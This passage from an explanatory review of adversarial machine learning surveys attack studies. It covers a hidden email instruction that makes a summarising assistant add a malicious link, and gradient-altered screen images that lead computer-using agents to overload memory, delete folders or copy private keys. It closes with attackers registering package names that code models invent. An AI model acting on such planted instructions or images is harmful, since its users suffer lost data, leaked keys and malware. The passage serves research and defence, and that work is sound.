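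These were professional testers imitating attackers, so only the remark about forums describes what outsiders do. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report success rates for either kind of method. They recommend trying simple techniques first, so a team that follows their advice may succeed before it needs to compute a gradient.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports on a contest with $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges, in which people attacked defended language models acting as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. The paper calls human attackers "often the most effective adversaries" and reports that they consistently outperform automated methods on leading models, especially when a defence changes or depends on context. However, contestants could see the agent's reasoning and tool use after each attempt, and most real attackers would see less. The comparison is also limited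 to the automated methods of 2025, which may improve.

The contest did measure the size of an attack by the length of its text, which contestants tried to keep as short as possible. Researchers can compare these attacks by length, as they compare image attacks by ε, but length doesn't measure how far an attack is from an original input.

Another kind of stealth is to hide instructions from the user. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of a scammer who emails someone whose AI assistant summarises their messages. The email contains a hidden instruction that tells the assistant to include a malicious link. The attacker benefits if nobody notices the instruction, but has no reason to make the email resemble any earlier one.

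### Images that misdirect computer-using agents

Some agents operate a computer by interpreting screenshots and then clicking, typing or running commands, so anyone who can place a picture on the screen can influence what the agent does. Such agents may be the kind of real system that Gilmer and colleagues looked for in 2018 and did not find, one whose attackers would need to make a change that nobody could detect.

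Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, used gradients to alter pictures in a desktop background and a social media post so that an agent would carry out the attacker's instructions. They kept the changes within a small l-infinity limit so that each picture would look harmless to a person. In the experiments, the agent either overloaded the computer's memory or opened a pornographic website. The altered area covered about a seventh of the screen.

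A picture made for a single screen never worked on other screens, but pictures made for many tasks and screens at once were much more reliable. The table gives the success rates of these pictures on tasks and screens that the attackers had not used to make them. The ranges cover different pictures and goals, and the two columns show results at the model's least and most random settings.

| Test | Least random | Most random |
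|---|---|---|
| New tasks and screens | 100% | 75–90% |
| Also with different software for locating items on the screen | 40–98% | 24–71% |
| Social media post seen after the agent had already taken several steps | 42–67% | 38–45% |

One picture worked on all three models it was designed for but did not transfer well to a fourth, so substitute models are of limited use, at least for this attack. The team worked with open models in a test environment. Attackers would need to know which models their victims use and be able to compute gradients on those models or similar enough ones. Aichberger and colleagues reply that a picture seen by hundreds of millions of agents could do harm even if it worked only one time in a million.

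*AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such pictures would do real damage when an agent came across them on a web page. The 600 test cases covered every combination of 15 harmful goals, two web pages, four harmless tasks and five models. The model produced the attacker's text in 84.5% of cases, but the agent's software recognised it as the action the attacker intended in only 47.0%. The intended harm, such as a deleted folder or a copied private key, occurred in 20.3%. In some of these cases the agent then continued the user's original task, so the user might not have noticed anything.

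This was also a laboratory study. The researchers controlled the web pages, used isolated computers and made a separate picture for each model. They allowed changes of up to about 32 on the scale from 0 to 255, four times the usual limit of 8. Elsayed and colleagues used the same limit, and people could see those changes. Neither study of agents reports an attack on real users.

The two studies describe a plausible attacker with reason to use both gradients and small changes. If a picture looks ordinary, people may share it and moderators may leave it up. Aichberger and colleagues add that filters are getting better at catching malicious text and pop-ups are easier to notice. If those defences improve, attackers could find altered pictures more attractive, just as a better phishing detector could make gradients worth the effort.

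But these attackers don't need a strictly indistinguishable perturbation, because they choose the starting picture and viewers have no original to compare the result with. An abstract design that looked nothing like the starting picture would work equally well if viewers took it for decoration. The picture only has to be what Gilmer and colleagues call non-suspicious. The small l-infinity limit is a convenient way to achieve that, because a photograph with slightly altered pixels still looks like a photograph.

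The strict case would require somebody to compare the two versions. Suppose an advertising network's staff approve a picture, and the advertiser later replaces it with an altered copy. If the staff compare the two by eye, the advertiser needs a change they can't see, but software that compares the files exactly will reject any change.

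## When is a train-test mismatch a security problem?

An attacker can fool an image classifier without altering a picture. If the classifier makes mistakes on ordinary photographs, the attacker can keep submitting such photographs until it gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this a test set attack. Every defence in their survey was open to it, because each made some errors on its test data.

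### Searching with ordinary inputs

Suppose a model gets a share r of ordinary inputs wrong, and the attacker's tries are independent of one another. The chance of finding at least one mistake in n tries is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

At an error rate r of 5%, an attacker has about a 51% chance of finding an error within 14 inputs and a 95% chance within 59. The first error takes 1/r tries on average, or 20. The attacker needs no gradients or knowledge of the model, only a supply of inputs and a way to see which one worked. If they can reuse that input, they succeed every time from then on.

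A defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs shortens the search. The table shows by how much for two of the CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's comparison.

| Model | Error rate on clean images | Average tries to find a mistake | Tries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary classifier | 0.5% | 200 | 598 |
| Most robust model | 6.4% | 16 | 46 |

Gilmer and colleagues cite eleven papers whose defences raise the error rate on test data. They think researchers should assume that such a defence makes a system less secure, unless they can explain why the application tolerates the extra errors. The robust model resists small changes far better than the ordinary one, so which is safer depends on what the attacker can do. An attacker who can upload a thousand pictures will probably get past both.

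Train-test mismatch further shortens an attacker's search for an error, because the attacker can choose the kind of input that the model handles badly. The ordinary network that Ford and colleagues tested misclassified about half of the images with glass blur, so an attacker who submitted similar images would need about two tries.

The attack works only for someone who can choose the input, such as the troll but not the harasser. It is also less effective when the attacker needs one specific wrong answer. *A Research Agenda* (Goodfellow, 2019) suggests roughly estimating the chance of getting that answer by dividing the error rate by the number of classes. With ten classes and a 2% error rate, the average number of tries rises from 50 to 500. In speech recognition, where each output is a whole sentence, there are so many possible outputs that the targeted attack hardly works even on a model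 with no defence.

### Repeating a mistake

Submitting unusual inputs breaks the "identically distributed" part of the i.i.d. assumption, and repeating an input because it worked before breaks the "independent" part. Goodfellow argues that research has focused on unusual inputs and neglected repetition.

The standard measure of robustness is the expected worst-case loss, which averages over starting images drawn at random. An attacker who can choose both the starting image and the change to it has an easier problem, because they can maximise the loss over both. A model with 75% robust accuracy may still fail every time against this attacker, who needs only one image from the other 25%.

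Goodfellow works through an example with a CIFAR-10 classifier that gets 2% of images wrong and an attacker who may submit 10,000. The attacker needs 50 tries on average to find a mistake and then repeats it 9,950 times, so the classifier's error rate is 99.51%. For an attacker with m tries, he approximates the error rate as

(m − 1/r) / m.

As the number of tries m grows, the error rate under attack approaches 100% for any ordinary error rate r above zero. Goodfellow calculates that keeping the rate under attack to 5% over 10,000 tries would require an ordinary error rate of about one in 10,000. That is too optimistic, because his formula assumes every attacker waits exactly the average time to find a mistake. At one error in 10,000, the attacker has a 63% chance of finding a mistake within 10,000 tries, and the average error rate under attack is about 37%. Keeping that average to 5% requires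 an ordinary error rate of about one in 100,000. Goodfellow doubts that any fixed model could reach even one in 10,000 on many tasks, because the best possible classifier would probably make more errors than that.

Adversarial training and certificates don't solve this problem. Both are meant to produce a fixed model that makes fewer errors inside norm balls, but a fixed model gives the same wrong answer each time it receives the same input.

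### Models that change between runs

Randomizing a model's answers helps only a little. Suppose the model draws each answer according to fixed probabilities. If the most likely answer to some input is wrong, the correct answer has a probability of at most one half, so an attacker who repeats that input succeeds at least half the time. Finding such an input takes more work, because the attacker has to try each candidate several times to estimate how often it succeeds. A model that can decline to answer makes fewer mistakes, but the attacker can still repeat any that remain.

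Goodfellow therefore proposes models that keep changing while they are in use. His simplest example stores every input and gives no answer if one is repeated. An attacker can then use each mistake only once, so the error rate under a test set attack is no higher than the ordinary error rate. Giving no answer is acceptable in some applications. For example, a spam filter could treat every unclassified message as spam.

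That rule would also block a legitimate newsletter sent to two people. Attackers could get around it by altering each copy slightly, so the defender would also have to reject near matches. The defence fails completely against someone with a copy of the model, who can find 10,000 different mistakes in private and submit each one once. Goodfellow hopes that later designs will change unpredictably enough that a stolen copy quickly goes out of date.

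Developers now train a model, test it and then leave its parameters alone, so the test results still apply when people use it. If the model keeps learning after release, an update could ruin it, and Goodfellow accepts that nobody can yet verify in advance that a training method will keep producing reliable updates. He expects changing models to need other measures too, such as asking people to label suspicious inputs and limiting the number of queries. The article is a research proposal and reports no experiments. He calls the memory defence impractical and offers it only to show that a changing model can do something that no fixed model can.

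### Do more errors make a model easier to attack?

The main text of the 2018 paper by Gilmer and colleagues says that a classifier should be easier to attack the more of the input space it gets wrong. A footnote directs readers to a separate subsection where Goodfellow, one of the five authors, disagrees.

He holds that the volume of errors is usually irrelevant. Ordinary use depends on how often people run into errors, while security depends on whether errors are easy to find, whether an attacker can repeat them reliably and whether different models share them, which would let the attacker search for them on a substitute model. His example is the fast gradient sign method, which produces exactly one altered image from each starting image. Each altered image is a single point with no volume, so random sampling would never land on it. Yet most undefended models are very likely to misclassify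 these images, and an attacker can calculate each one in a single step.

The example shows that a model can be easy to attack even if it has only a negligible volume of errors at the places an attacker would look. Reducing errors can still help, but the arithmetic of the test set attack suggests that the benefit depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Suppose developers halve a model's error rate from 2% to 1%. If the system locks an account after five tries, the attacker's chance of success falls from 9.6% to 4.9%. If the attacker has 10,000 tries, success is practically certain at either error rate.

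Two scenarios in Goodfellow's 2019 article show why it matters whether attackers can test a system in private. In the first, a guard at the entrance to a secure building photographs each visitor, and face recognition software checks whether the person is on a list of those allowed in. An intruder wearing glasses designed to fool the software has to test them in person. A failed attempt may end in arrest, and someone who returns each day in different glasses looks more suspicious every time, so a low error rate deters intruders. In the second, the software is on sale, so attackers can buy a copy and test glasses at home until they find a member of their group whom it lets in. A low error rate then only makes it harder to recruit a suitable person.

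The other scenario is a detector of faked images that is right 99% of the time. People who want to damage a political cause can upload many different fakes from anonymous accounts and see which ones the detector flags. If it misses 1% of fakes, they need 100 uploads on average to get one through. Many different pictures would serve their purpose, and they can spread whichever one gets through widely. Because the detector didn't flag it, people might even find it more convincing than if no detector existed. Halving the error rate would raise the average to 200 uploads.

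The rule from Goodfellow's co-authors works best where attackers get few tries or each try is risky, and his objection is strongest where they can keep trying without risk. He also warns against designing only for the case where no attacker ever appears, which is too optimistic, or only for the case where every input comes from an attacker, which is too pessimistic.

### How common attacks must be for a defence to pay

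If a defence lowers accuracy on clean inputs and raises it on attacked ones, developers need to know how often attacks will occur. Write L for the loss in clean accuracy, G for the gain in accuracy under attack and p for the share of inputs that come from attackers. Using the defence costs (1 − p)L in accuracy and gains pG. The two are equal at the break-even rate,

p = L / (L + G).

Below the break-even attack rate, the undefended model gives more correct answers overall, and above it the defended model does. In Bunzel's comparison, this rate is about 7% for the CIFAR-10 models.

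Goodfellow and Gilmer and colleagues both use an ImageNet example with nearly the same result, 7.1%. The defence in that example comes from *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018). Logits are the scores a network gives each class before turning them into probabilities. The method trains the network on clean and attacked images, and penalises differences between the scores for a clean image and those for its attacked copy. Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 16 out of 255, compared with 0.7% for a network with regular training. If the 7.1% was calculated from those accuracies, the defence lowered clean accuracy by about 2.1 points.

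The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an accidental error, G counts ten times as much and the break-even rate falls below 1%. Goodfellow adds that attackers may target weaker models more often, so p can depend on which model the developers pick. He also notes that measured accuracy under attack is only an upper limit, since a better attack could lower it.

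Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked a model that Kannan and colleagues had released. The original tests used attacks of at most 10 steps. With up to 1,000 steps, the model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, and it gave the label the attacker wanted 98.6% of the time. The defence had made the loss surface bumpier, which slowed the search for errors but did not remove them. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said that their paper had used different models, which they had not released. The reported 27.9% accuracy was never directly refuted for those models, but nobody else could check it either.

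In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested another released model, for a smaller version of ImageNet, and cut its accuracy under attack from 31.8% to 3.6%. On CIFAR-10, with the same limit of 16, a model they trained themselves with the defence kept 10.7% accuracy under their strongest attack, compared with zero for an undefended network. They could not tell whether this was real robustness or whether the attack had failed to find some of the model's errors.

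The table shows the break-even formula applied to these results. For the second row, we assume that the released ImageNet model loses as much clean accuracy as the one in the original example.

| Defence compared with no defence | Loss on clean images (points) | Gain under attack (points) | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, as first reported | 2.1 | 27.2 | 7.1% |
| ImageNet, released model under the longer attack | 2.1 | At most 0.6 | At least 78% |
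| CIFAR-10, 10-step attack | 11.5 | 23.6 | 33% |
| CIFAR-10, 400-step attack from 100 random starts | 11.5 | 10.7 | 52% |

One defence seemed worthwhile if one input in 14 was an attack. When others tested the version available to them, they found it worthwhile only if most inputs were attacks. Anyone who uses the formula should therefore check how its answer changes under a stronger attack before relying on it.

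Repetition changes the result even more, because an attacker who finds one mistake in each model can repeat it and reduce both models to zero accuracy on attacked inputs. G is then zero and the break-even rate is 100%, so the model that is more accurate on clean images is always the better choice.

### What makes an accidental failure exploitable

A failure is worth an attacker's time if the attacker can gain from it, find or produce an input that triggers it, get that input to the model, and repeat the failure as often as needed. A thief with a stolen phone may need it to work only once. Train-test mismatch mainly makes mistakes easier to find, and doesn't create a motive or give anyone access to the model.

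A failure can meet three of the conditions without being a security problem. Suppose a decorative frame makes a traffic camera's software misread a number plate that people can read easily. Any driver can buy the frame and cause the same misreading repeatedly. But the misreading leads staff to review the photograph, and Gilmer and colleagues add that anyone fined by mistake can contest it in court, so the driver gains nothing. The operator should still correct the error to protect people from wrong fines. The same misreading would be worth exploiting at a car park whose barrier opened automatically for subscribers, if the frame made the software read a driver's number as a subscriber's.

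One failure of language models that write code meets all four conditions. Programmers often install packages, which are ready-made pieces of code, by name from public registries such as PyPI and npm. Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Usually the installation fails. But as *Importing Phantoms* (2025) explains, almost anybody can register an unused name, so an attacker can upload malicious code under it. Programmers who follow the model's advice then install the attacker's package.

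By registering a package name that a model has invented, attackers can control code that runs on other people's computers. They can find such names by asking ordinary programming questions of the same models that programmers use. According to Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem*, Joseph Spracklen and colleagues found that 43% of invented names came back in all ten repeats of a question. Aleksandr Churilov put the same study's questions to five newer models for *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026). Mittelstand Cafe's *Paket-Halluzination* reports that between 4.62% and 6.10% of the package names were invented, and that all five models invented the same 127 names. After Churilov had alerted PyPI and a security company, 53 of these were still open to registration. His paper has not been peer-reviewed, and he compared the names with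 registry lists from January 2024, so some packages he counted as invented may have appeared since.

These errors are repeatable and shared between models, two of the properties Goodfellow considers important for security. The attacker doesn't have to submit anything to the victim's model, because programmers ask the questions themselves. Those questions aren't adversarial examples under the norm-bounded or the attacker-designed definition, because nobody altered them and nobody asked them in order to cause a mistake.

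Outside the laboratory, the invented package name "react-codeshift" spread to 237 GitHub repositories. It seems to combine the names of two real packages. When a researcher registered it to keep attackers away, people or programs downloaded it (Mynavi News, *AIが「存在しないパッケージ」を推薦、20万種類超を確認 新たな攻撃の入口に*, 2026). Root.cz describes PhantomRaven, a campaign exposed in October 2025, as one of the first large public cases in which investigators identified this kind of attack. Loupia (2026), in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, reports nearly 800 malicious packages published on npm within 48 hours and links their plausible names to model errors. The names alone don't establish that link, because a plausible name could also deceive a programmer who had never asked a model.

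A model that recommends a nonexistent software package makes the same mistake whether or not an attacker has registered the package's name, but the mistake can lead someone to install malware only if an attacker has. A registry can prevent this by reserving the invented names, even if models keep recommending them.
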